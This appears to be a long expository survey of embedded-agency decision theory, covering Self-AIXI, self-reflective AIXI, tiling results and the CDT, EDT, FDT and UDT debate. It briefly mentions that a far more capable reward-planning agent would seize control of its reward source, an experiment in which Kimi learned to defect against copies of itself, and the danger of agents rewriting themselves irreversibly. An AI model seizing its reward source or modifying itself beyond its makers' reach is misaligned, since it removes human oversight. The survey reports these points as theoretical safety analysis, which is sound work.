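Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not plan. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. It evaluates each action by predicting how the environment will respond and how it will itself act afterwards, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Wyeth notes that the design was meant as a model of how systems distil planning into habits, not as a theory of embedded agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* compares Self-AIXI to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

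Wyeth's own proposal of July 2025, self-reflective AIXI, uses a single mixture over actions and percepts, with a reflective oracle to supply the grain of truth. Its rule is

next action = arg max over a of E[future reward given h, a],

where the expectation covers the agent's own later actions as well as the percepts. Like Orseau and Ring's equation, it has only one maximum, here over the present action. After some visits to the contaminated room, the robot predicts that it will open the valve half the time. It values the room at −5 and stays out, without any special correction for radiation.

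Wyeth gives general conditions under which this works. If the environment, the agent's policy and the corruption are all programs with access to the oracle, the agent's predictions become accurate along the history it experiences. If the corruption also gives every action at least some fixed minimum chance of occurring, the agent gains experience of every action, and its choice is eventually close to the best available.

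Under this rule, self-reflective AIXI does not compensate for consistent faults in its actions, whereas hardened AIXI does. If a fault always swaps two buttons, hardened AIXI learns to aim for one to press the other. Self-reflective AIXI selects the button it wants pressed, so the other gets pressed instead. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory should identify the action an agent should want if it has control.

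| Agent | What it predicts | What it chooses | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts, given its recorded actions | A plan, assuming control of every later step | Cannot learn that its later actions may go wrong |
| Hardened AIXI | Percepts, given the actions it meant to take | A plan, as above | Recalculates its whole past and never predicts its own actions |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | A plan, as above | AIXI's guarantee of learning |
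| Self-AIXI | Percepts and its own actions, in separate mixtures | The next action | Confidence that it will carry out a plan |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts together, with an oracle | The next action | Confidence that it will carry out a plan |

Wyeth shows that when Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI both use reflective oracles, each assigns any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other assigns it. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. They start with different biases, which enough evidence can overcome.

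It is less clear what happens if self-reflective AIXI reads its own source code. It would become almost certain of its next action, and to evaluate any other action it would have to suppose that it did something it considered nearly impossible. The mixture gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the value of that action would still be defined. But it would depend on whichever odd hypotheses still allowed the action, as in the choice between the $5 and $10 bills. Wyeth leaves this problem open.

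### Sink or swim

An agent that doubts its future self can miss an opportunity that a planner would take. In an example that Wyeth credits to Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also let itself sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, which is worth 1. An agent that chooses only its next action values jumping at q, its estimate of the probability that it would swim. If q is 0.3, it stays put.

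The estimate is wrong, because once in the water the agent would compare swimming with sinking and choose to swim. But it never learns this, because it never jumps. The proof that Self-AIXI approaches optimal behaviour excludes such cases with a technical assumption about behaviour off the agent's usual path. Wyeth objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it amounts to assuming that the agent already knows it would swim.

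Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a condition on what the agent believes about itself, which can be written as

belief ≥ (1 − δ) × (the true environment, with the agent following its own policy).

The theorem was that in a deterministic environment, for any tolerance ε, there is a δ small enough that an agent meeting this condition earns within ε of the best possible reward. An agent that picks the best next action and is nearly sure it will keep doing so would then do almost as well as a perfect planner, and it could still learn that radiation sometimes alters its actions.

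Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof relies on the agent's estimates for actions that it doesn't take, and those can be too low. In the island example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own policy, which is to stay, and gives the other 1% to being an erratic agent that occasionally jumps and then sinks. To value jumping, it supposes that it has jumped. That rules out the first hypothesis, under which it never jumps, so only the erratic one is left and the agent values jumping at 0. It therefore stays, as its policy prescribes, and gets 0.5 instead of 1, and the result is the same if it is 99.9999% sure.

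Wyeth doubts the theorem is true as stated, but thinks it might hold with a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle. The notice was still on the post in May 2026, and no repair of the theorem itself seems to have appeared.

In February 2026, Kim and Lee proved a related result for a modified Self-AIXI that takes a random action at a small fixed rate. Given a grain of truth, this agent eventually comes within a chosen margin of optimal, without the disputed assumption. The random jumps prevent the true hypothesis from being ruled out when the agent supposes that it has jumped. They also occasionally put the agent in the water, where it discovers that it swims.

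The random actions have to be rare because they reduce reward. For AIQI, whose proof is almost the same, a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 allow at most one random action in 10,000 steps. With two possible actions, the less favoured one then occurs once in 20,000 steps. The bound on the agent's error about that action is 20,000 times its overall prediction error, and 400 million times for a sequence of two such actions. The result therefore concerns the very long run. It also doesn't protect an agent that drowns because its random action was to sink, since nothing it could do afterwards would earn more reward.

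Other researchers try to build agents that trust their future selves from the outset. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent's properties "tile", meaning the agent keeps them over time. Earlier work required agents to prove that their actions would meet some criterion, but Löb's theorem was an obstacle. The paper uses expected utility instead and sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT.

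In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (July 2025), Wyeth argues against requiring this property from the start. The usual case for it is that an updating agent, given the chance, would rewrite itself to act like a UDT agent from then on, so a designer may as well build one to begin with. Wyeth replies that the designer already knows things the new agent doesn't. If the agent makes sacrifices for universes the designer knows aren't real, Wyeth considers that an alignment failure, even if the agent prospers. Wyeth therefore thinks agents should keep updating at least until they know more than we do. Until then, designers could deny them the means to rewrite themselves, or give them a prior that makes them cautious about doing so. On this view, embedded agents' uncertainty about their own later actions is a central problem, and a theory that covers only agents without that uncertainty doesn't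 address it.

### Cooperation between similar agents

The same methods apply when the world contains other agents. In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which independently combined joint prediction with a grain of truth. The paper starts from the problem that standard reinforcement learning improves a policy using past data, which is a poor guide when the other agents are learning too. An agent that tries to predict the others must also predict their predictions of it, and so on without end.

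Meulemans and colleagues study embedded Bayesian agents, which hold beliefs about whole universes. A universe is a program that generates both the agent's actions and everything else, including the other agents and how they learn. Each agent predicts its own next action along with the next percept. If its hypotheses include the true universe, a condition called having a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the truth even though all the agents keep changing, and the agents' predictions about each other become consistent. Meulemans and colleagues first work out how agents with a grain of truth behave, then use reflective oracles to build agents that have one while considering every computable universe.

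An embedded agent's beliefs about itself are connected to its beliefs about others. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, as copies of one AI model do, or because they have found similar solutions to the same task. A prior that favours short programs builds in some of this similarity. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, a program for a universe with two unrelated agents needs 2,000 bits to describe them, while a program for a universe with two copies might need 1,020, including 20 for the instruction to use the first description twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

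The initial probability that the other agent is a copy can be very low. The universe with copies is more probable than any particular universe with an unrelated agent, but there are so many unrelated agents that the copy hypothesis could have a probability of only about 2^(−20), or one in a million. Matching choices can raise that probability quickly. If an unrelated agent would make the same choice half the time, each match doubles the odds that the other agent is a copy, so 20 matches in a row bring the probability to about 50%. That exceeds the 43% threshold worked out earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, so an evidential agent would cooperate after the twentieth match.

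These agents cooperate for evidential reasons. An agent that considers cooperating takes this as a sign that it lives in a universe where agents like it cooperate. Unlike an FDT agent, it does not have to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output. But it updates on what it sees, so it should still take both boxes when it can see the million and refuse to pay Omega after the coin lands tails.

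In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, no player would gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Meulemans and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others.
- In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is the best response when the agents take their true similarities into account.

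When two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but copies that recognise each other can cooperate in an embedded equilibrium.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a subjective equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. If two copies each believe that the other will defect whatever happens, both defect, and what they see agrees with their beliefs. Likewise, the agent that stays on its island is making the best response to a false belief that it never tests.

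Random exploration would test such beliefs, but it may also destroy the cooperation. Suppose two copies normally cooperate, but each independently makes a random choice 10% of the time and so defects 5% of the time. When one defects, the other still cooperates in 95% of cases. The average recorded payoff is then 4.8 for defecting (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1) and 2.85 for cooperating (0.95 × 3), and an agent that relies on these averages will start to defect. Kim and Lee prove that a group of exploring AIQI agents approaches a Nash equilibrium. The exploration that corrects unjustified self-doubt can therefore also lead an agent to believe that its choice is no evidence about its twin's, and it is an open question how to get the first effect without the second.

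Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as a model for systems built on language models, which also predict actions and percepts in one sequence. The resemblance is closest before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, developers usually use the predictive model as a starting point for the policy and reward whatever worked, as in the experiment in which Kimi learned to defect against its copies.

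### Agents with no limit on computation

All these agents have unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant object that dualistic agents have to be larger than their environments. Reflective oracles only partly answer this objection, because they let an agent reason about others as powerful as itself, but a physical agent also faces a world too large for it to compute.

Simply capping the computation does not solve the problem. Soares considers an inductor that examines only short programs running for at most t steps between observations. Examining them all takes the inductor more than t steps, so any world containing it also takes more than t steps to compute. The inductor therefore assigns zero probability to every world in which it exists.

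An unlimited agent also has no use for tools that save thought. A calculator would help a person multiply two 20-digit numbers, but it is worthless to an agent like AIXI, which already knows the answer. The theory therefore can't explain when an agent should make notes, how long it should think or whether a faster processor is worth its price. Wyeth and Hutter call the lack of computing limits a serious weakness of the reflective version of AIXI, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. In the Heating Up game, the self-predicting agents could learn that cracking the box leads to heat, but they couldn't decide to think less.

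Wyeth once hoped that an AIXI-like supervisor could help here by sending a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but concluded that the supervisor was too powerful for this setup to be informative. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal with limited computation directly, and thinks that studying approximations may do more. The theory could even end up as a "theory of nothing", because every agent in a computationally limited universe is itself limited. One could define the ideal agent as the limit of agents with increasing computing power, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than its environment's.

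Wyeth sees two existing approaches to limited computation. One, used in UDT, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims. The best current proposals for doing this outperform all heuristics that run in polynomial time, but take exponential time themselves. The other, infra-Bayesianism, avoids such probabilities, and Wyeth finds it more promising. In July 2026, a group including Wyeth announced AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that plans to use AIXI to model the risks of superintelligent systems and to develop and test safeguards.

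## Whether the levels compete or answer different questions

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, someone who sees a full box gains an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, yet people who would leave the small box do far better on average. Several writers see no conflict, because they hold that taking both boxes is the best act and leaving the small box is the best policy. If they are right, CDT and UDT answer different questions, and much of the argument between their defenders is a misunderstanding.

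### One standard for acts, rules and characters

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) sets out this view most fully. He starts from a distinction in ethics between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on, than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill regards CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly recommend FDT on the grounds that its followers gain more utility, which is a reason to adopt it as a procedure. He concludes that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT".

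MacAskill's own proposal applies one standard to everything:

right x = arg max over x of EU(x),

where x can be an act, a rule, a character or anything else that someone might evaluate. He favours the causal version, global CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is then the right act, but a cooperator may still be the right sort of person to be, for instance if people meet repeatedly or can tell what others are like.

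In *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth is similarly fairly convinced that FDT is correct within its domain, but expects action theory to be more useful in practice. According to Demski, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann thinks that UDT simply applies EDT's standard to policies instead of acts, so the two theories give different answers because they address different questions. *You're Not One "You"*, a forum essay, also attributes much of the dispute to people talking past each other.

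Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange that parents could want to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children, in case the children adopted it and did worse. MacAskill replies that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory. He adds that no brain could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so the best procedure for a person is a collection of rules of thumb. Both points belong to the agent level, since the first concerns enemies who target a way of thinking and the second concerns the effort that thinking takes.

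In his best-known example, the two verdicts differ as much as possible. A chooser must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and taking it means burning to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated the chooser and put the bomb in Left only if she expected the chooser to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right.

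Taking Right is clearly the better act, since it costs $100 and taking Left is fatal. But a policy of taking Left leads to death with a probability of only 10^(−24), while a policy of taking Right always costs $100. The policy of taking Left is therefore better for anyone who counts death as a loss of less than

$100 × 10^24 = $10^26.

FDT recommends Left. MacAskill objects that someone who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. A compatibilist can agree that choosing Left is a good policy but a terrible act. FDT's calculation assumes that the simulated chooser also saw a bomb, but one commenter points out that the description doesn't specify this.

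Global CDT and UDT can disagree about which policy is best. Suppose someone first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails. Given their current beliefs, becoming the sort of person who pays Omega would lose them $100 and gain them nothing, so global CDT favours refusing both as an act and as a policy. To get UDT's answer, a compatibilist has to evaluate the policy using the beliefs the person held before the toss. The two theories therefore differ in which beliefs they use as well as in what they evaluate.

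### Earlier arguments about keeping to a plan

Philosophers were arguing about good plans that require bad acts well before anyone proposed UDT. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, a billionaire offers $1 million to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention at midnight and the money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason to drink. But people who foresee this can't intend to drink, so they can't win the money. The best intention is to drink and the best act is not to, but nobody can simply choose both.

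Derek Parfit describes a way around this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because it is rational for the man to take the drug even though he then acts irrationally. MacAskill avoids the phrase because the disposition is rational but the act is not, so no single thing is both rational and irrational.

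David Gauthier disagrees about the act. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares straightforward maximisers, who always do what pays best at the time, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they take to be like themselves. Suppose half the population is of each kind, and they play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind. If everyone defects in all other meetings, the average payoffs are

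constrained: 1 + p − 0.5q

straightforward: 1 + 2q.

Being constrained pays when p exceeds 2.5q. Gauthier then argues that if a disposition is rational, the acts that express it are rational too.

Edward McClennen reaches a similar conclusion about plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser carries out a good plan because it is the plan, even when someone without the plan would act differently. They can drink the toxin without needing a drug or a costly contract. Parfit and MacAskill deny that the rationality of a plan makes the acts it requires rational, while defenders of UDT side with Gauthier and McClennen.

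Ethics has a similar division. Act utilitarians judge each act by its consequences. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which MacAskill uses as an illustration, judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set. UDT likewise judges policies by their expected utility and acts by whether the best policy prescribes them. One reader of Wyeth's first essay matched action theory to act utilitarianism, policy theory to rule-based ethics and agent theory to virtue ethics. The last match is the loosest, because virtue ethicists focus on character and rarely discuss hardware.

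### Demski's case against the compatibilists

In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that the levels compete. He describes three stances a decision theorist can take. On the advice stance, the theorist tells someone what to do given their beliefs. On the design stance, the theorist tests how well a procedure performs in a situation. On the naturalist stance, the theorist studies agents as they occur in the world. These stances correspond roughly to Wyeth's three levels, but Wyeth would make the levels separate fields, while Demski regards them as perspectives on a single field.

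José Luis Bermúdez also connects three uses of decision theory in *Decision Theory and Rationality*: guiding action, assessing choices and explaining behaviour. He argues that a theory supplemented to do one of these must do the others as well, and concludes that no such theory can do any of them. A reviewer of the book found this last step less convincing.

Demski's main argument has four premises:

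1. To test a decision theory, we need a full decision problem, including how the chooser came to face the choice.
2. A problem counts against a procedure only if the procedure receives accurate beliefs in it.
3. The most general standard of accuracy allows predictors to imagine situations that never arise.
4. The better procedure is the one that earns more on average.

If all four hold, leaving the small box is the better answer to transparent Newcomb, and compatibilists can't dismiss it as an answer to a different question.

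Demski's definitions support the first premise. A decision-point consists of a chooser's beliefs and the available actions, such as "I see a full box and can take one or both". A procedure and a problem are then functions:

decision procedure: decision-point → action

decision problem: decision procedure → (utility, world).

Transparent Newcomb can be written as a short program. The program checks what the procedure would do on seeing a full box, fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly, shows the procedure the result, takes its choice and pays out.

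Demski made an early version of this argument in a 2019 comment on MacAskill's essay. He wrote that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way for agents to end up in it. Bomb meets that condition. If a trillion trillion people would take Left, on average one of them burns and the others save $100 each, so Demski doesn't find the choice of Left bizarre. MacAskill agrees about these numbers, but he is asking what the one person in front of the bomb should do.

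### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is a standard objection to EDT, and Demski uses it to show what a bare decision-point leaves out. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion and all of them get cancer, while nobody else does. Of those with the lesion 80% smoke, and of those without it 20% do. Half of all smokers then have the lesion, compared with 5.9% of non-smokers. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer costs 100, the expected utilities are:

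| Theory | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49 | −0.059 × 100 = −5.9 |
| CDT | 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19 | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |

An evidential agent seems to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence. Suppose the lesion affects smoking only through an urge that people nearly always act on, and that 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of others feel it. A chooser who notices the urge already knows that the chance of a lesion is 50%, and smoking is no further evidence of one. Smoking is then worth −49 and abstaining −50. Without the urge, the figures are −4.9 and −5.9, so an evidential agent smokes in both cases, as a causal agent does. The defence works only if the chooser can feel the urge and the lesion has no other influence on the choice.

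Demski objects that nobody can put a CDT agent into this problem as described. A causal agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and 20% of smokers have the lesion instead of 50%. Causal agents who know how they decide must therefore either disbelieve the statistics or think the statistics apply only to other people.

| Who is choosing | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion | Average utility |
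|---|---|---|---|
| The population described | 50% | 5.9% | −19.7 |
| People who always smoke | 20% | (none) | −19 |
| People who always abstain | (none) | 20% | −20 |

The last row creates the same difficulty for an evidential agent that always abstains. It believes that 5.9% of people who abstain have the lesion, but 20% of agents like itself do. The case against EDT depends on giving the agent statistics that its own behaviour would make false. If the agent had accurate beliefs, it would know that abstaining doesn't make it less likely to have the lesion.

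Transparent Newcomb does not have this fault. The chooser's policy affects how often the large box is full, but anyone who sees it full is right. Some procedures rarely or never reach a given decision point, but none receives false information there.

When a procedure can't fit into a problem, Demski usually counts that in the procedure's favour, because it will never face the problem. He allows that in some cases the misfit counts against the procedure.

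### Two ways to be accurate

Under observation calibration, the beliefs a procedure receives after an observation must match the facts in the worlds where someone makes that observation. Under subjective-state calibration, they must match the facts across all occasions when the problem calls the procedure with those beliefs, including calls that a predictor imagines.

Observation calibration and subjective-state calibration can differ on transparent Newcomb. Suppose a perfect predictor simulates the chooser looking at a full box. If the simulated chooser takes both boxes, the real box stays empty, so a chooser who takes both sees a full box only in the simulation. The belief "the box is full" is then false every time the procedure receives it. Observation calibration permits this because no full box ever appears in the actual world. Subjective-state calibration doesn't, so the procedure must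 instead receive the information that the box appears full and that it may be in a simulation. That gives even a causal agent a reason to leave the small box, as in the earlier simulation argument.

Subjective-state calibration therefore suits theories that update on what the chooser sees, and observation calibration suits UDT. Demski prefers observation calibration because he thinks it covers more problems. Nearly every problem that meets the subjective standard also meets the observation standard after a change in the probability space, while translating in the other direction seems to require weaker predictors. He could still be persuaded that the two are equally general. The subjective standard also depends on how an agent should count its copies, and a predictor could change the problem just by imagining the chooser, even if it never acted on what it imagined.

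Demski concedes that observation calibration is awkward for EDT, because a procedure with accurate beliefs about itself gives zero probability to the actions it won't take, and EDT can't evaluate those actions. Demski also concedes that no real agent is perfectly calibrated, and would eventually replace the requirement with guarantees about learning.

The largest cost concerns the prior. UDT specifies the best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them, because the problem doesn't supply the prior. Suppose Omega asks for $100 after tails. If heads had an even chance, the policy of paying was worth $4,950. If heads had a chance of only 0.5%, it was worth

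0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50.

After the toss, the agent is certain of tails in both cases. Unless it has kept a record of the earlier odds, it can't tell which policy was better. Agents using CDT or EDT need no such record, since they refuse either way. Demski considers this requirement a small burden for agents such as AIXI, which come with a prior, but a large one where an agent's basic concepts change over time or where people and AI systems with different concepts need to trust each other. One remedy is for the agent to keep its prior alongside its current beliefs.

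### What the average takes for granted

The argument against compatibilism depends mostly on its fourth premise, that the better procedure earns more on average, and this premise already assumes the policy level. A procedure that assigns an action to every decision-point is a policy. A decision problem, by definition, responds only to the procedure's answers, as a policy theorist also assumes. Averaging over all the worlds the problem can produce means using the beliefs held before any observation. Given these choices, UDT counts as the better procedure almost by definition. Demski presents the conclusion as conditional on accepting this way of judging procedures.

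A compatibilist could accept the first two premises and average only over the people who see a full box. That comparison favours taking both boxes, and it also uses accurate beliefs and a well-specified problem. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) identifies the same assumption in Yudkowsky and Soares, who judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. Demski's definitions don't determine whether an act should get the same score as the pattern it belongs to.

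One of MacAskill's objections to this kind of average fails, however, because judging policies by earlier beliefs doesn't mean ignoring what one has learned. Suppose he expects to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tastes both kinds and discovers that he prefers hummus. He argues that judging by the prior would still make him choose avocado. Demski replies that the prior is for ranking policies, and that the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. If the prior chance of preferring avocado was 70%, and the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while following one's taste has an expected value of 1.

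The second premise, which requires accurate beliefs, can also be disputed. David Lewis, who defended CDT in a 1981 paper, thought that a decision theory should cover partly rational choosers, including people who lack full knowledge of themselves. Someone who can't detect the urge and doesn't know how they decide may reasonably apply the smoking statistics to their own case. For that person the smoking lesion is a real problem, and EDT gives poor advice. Demski answers that designers don't put flaws into an agent on purpose, and that even an agent that can't inspect its own reasoning should learn about its behaviour over time. This is a good answer for an agent that often makes similar choices, but someone who faces the choice once has no record to learn from, and designers can't always remove unwanted flaws.

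Another of Demski's arguments relies less on averages. On the naturalist stance, an agent is a collection of parts and decisions that serve a shared purpose, as a shark's skin helps it glide through the water it hunts in. Good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. This argument fits the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging well, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands. Once the coin has landed, paying costs $100, and whether the chooser gets the $10,000 depends only on what they would have done if it had landed the other way. The two possible selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, and advising both to refuse leaves both worse off than if both paid.

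In the original version, however, the self who sees tails pays $100 and never gets anything back. Refusing doesn't hurt both selves, so the rule against conflict doesn't forbid it. Demski accepts that an agent may care only about the world it turns out to be in, and suggests treating the coin's result as part of the agent's uncertainty about what it values. He expects a worked-out account to allow either paying or refusing. His argument therefore supports policy-level reasoning where every possible self gains from it, but doesn't refute the compatibilists' position where one self must lose for another to gain.

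### When an agent can rewrite itself

The levels also overlap when an agent can choose to change its own policy. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that a predictor with 99% accuracy will examine it on Tuesday and offer it Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. If the agent can rewrite its own program, CDT favours becoming an agent that takes one box, because the rewrite causes the better prediction, as signing the contract did in the earlier example. If the predictor had instead examined the agent on Sunday, the same rewrite could not affect the prediction and would lose the agent $1,000.

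Forum writers call the resulting agent "Son of CDT" and its evidential equivalent "Son of EDT". These successors agree with UDT about predictions and coin tosses made after they are created, but not always about earlier ones.

| Situation | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor examines the agent after the rewrite | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, predictor examined it earlier, contents unseen | Both boxes | One box | One box |
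| Omega tosses the coin after the rewrite | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Coin landed tails earlier and the agent knows it | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

A designer who expects predictors only in the future can start from any of the three theories and arrive at similar policies, which removes much of the practical disagreement between them. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth points out that people deciding how to build AI today are making an act-level choice among policies and agents, using everything they currently know. Wyeth doubts that this reasoning, if it is broadly Bayesian, can lead to a better theory of agency than Son of EDT.

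The last row is still disputed, as is the status of an act that the original agent would reject when the time came. Demski can argue that a theory is defective if its followers want to replace it. A compatibilist can reply that taking the drug in Parfit's robber example was rational, and that this doesn't show the theory recommending it was wrong.

The timing of the rewrite can also cause trouble. An agent that rewrites itself as soon as it is created knows almost nothing, so its successor may be stuck with commitments as badly founded as UDT's. Son of EDT does modestly better because it can use any mathematics it has worked out before each change. But it may also be drawn into the races to commit mentioned earlier. *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates these races with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins,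 because the other must then swerve.

Wyeth therefore thinks it unsafe to give a new agent unrestricted power to modify itself unless its makers can undo the changes. An EDT agent might also rewrite itself many times and end with a policy that nobody can summarise in a theory. Wyeth suspects people could still analyse how the agent would behave on the problems that matter.

### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

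In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published tiling results about theories that their followers don't want to replace. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, as the Monday example shows.

The theorem for UDT1.1, the version that ranks whole policies, has a short proof. For any policy that includes a self-rewrite, such as a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron, there is another in which the robot only pretends to solder and then behaves exactly as the altered robot would. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have equal utility, so a rewrite is never strictly better.

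Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT1.1 settles its response to every observation in one calculation, so its later self has nothing left to decide. A realistic agent has to trust a later self whose choices it can't yet predict. Their more ambitious theorem concerns the original UDT, which chooses one response at a time. In that theorem, the agent needs to know only that its later choices will follow the UDT rule.

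This theorem requires stronger assumptions. Each rewrite may change the response to only one observation and can't cause further rewrites. The agent must not face coordination problems like that of the two numbered copies. It must also estimate the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They have no theorem yet for agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations.

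The results show that a policy theory can be stable where CDT isn't, but only if outward behaviour is all that matters, as the policy level assumes. A program that finds the right answer too late to be paid, like the slow one described earlier, would do better by replacing itself with a faster one that gives the same answer.

Demski and colleagues also show how UDT can use evidence without giving up its prior. Before the deciding toss, Omega lets the agent watch some tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. With the earlier stakes of $100 and $10,000, paying is the better policy as long as the probability of tails is below 100/101 (about 99%). If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and refuse after 100 tails in a row. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should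 pay regardless of what it saw. UDT therefore recommends acting on the evidence exactly when Omega's forecast takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues would like the same to hold for what an agent learns by calculation, which would reduce the harm from bad early beliefs about mathematics, but they haven't achieved this.

### Groups as a further level

A reader of Wyeth's first essay asked whether "society theories" might form another level, above individual agents. Wyeth was unsure whether this would be the same kind of generalisation. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit calls for a theory of agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of departments and a department of people. He wants one kind of mathematical object to represent both the group and its members, so that a theorist can describe a company taking agency from its employees. He knows of no formalism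 that does this well. One reader proposed a simple model in which two people who each toss a coin to choose heads or tails can count as purposeful individually but not as a pair, because no goal would make their joint behaviour the single best option.

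## Three standards for a useful theory, and how each level meets them

A new level, for groups or anything else, is worth having only if someone can use it. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth distinguishes two uses. Researchers can use a theory as a model to work out how very capable systems would behave, or they can try to turn it into a program. Wyeth is mostly interested in models, and admits that the February 2025 essay on usefulness blurred the two.

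### Describing an agent and building one

Nobody can run AIXI, but it supports the prediction that an agent will probably seize control of whatever produces its reward if it plans to maximise a reward signal and is far more capable than anything around it. The equation also shows that this prediction might not apply to ordinary reinforcement learning. AIXI plans for reward at every step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward during training and afterwards runs whatever behaviour the system has learned.

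Wyeth trusts such models more when they show that a safety plan will fail than when they show that it will work. One convincing failure is enough to reject a plan, but a guarantee has to hold through vast increases in intelligence. A very capable agent may exploit any small mismatch between the model and the world.

One reader suggested replacing the two categories with a scale. Theorems about the exact code that an AI system runs are at one end, followed by theorems about an idealised algorithm that the code closely follows. Theorems about an algorithm that only inspired the code are further along, as Q-learning inspired deep Q-networks, which estimate the values of actions with a neural network. AIXI is at the far end. The reader wants safety arguments to be as close to the code as possible, while Wyeth doubts that anyone will get beyond the half of the scale further from the code.

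### The three standards

Wyeth's first standard is that a theory's definitions should be robust, meaning that arbitrary choices in them don't affect the results. The model example is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A machine with two symbols can compute the same functions as one with sixteen by writing each of the sixteen as a group of four, though it takes more steps. The lambda calculus, which has no tape, also gives the same functions. Wyeth adds that a theory should fail gracefully when its assumptions are only roughly true. Linear algebra does, because most smooth curves are nearly straight over short distances.

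The second standard, self-optimisation, is that an agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified. Bayesian probability doesn't specify a prior, but estimates that start from different priors usually converge with shared evidence. Suppose one person starts as if they had seen a coin land heads once and tails once, and another as if they had seen eight heads and two tails. The first expects heads 50% of the time and the second 80%. After both see 1,000 tosses with 300 heads, their estimates are 301/1,002 (30.0%) and 308/1,010 (30.5%). This standard is broader than Hutter's term "self-optimising", which concerns an agent's average reward. Wyeth's reason for the standard is that a theory that needs many facts built in by hand doesn't explain much.

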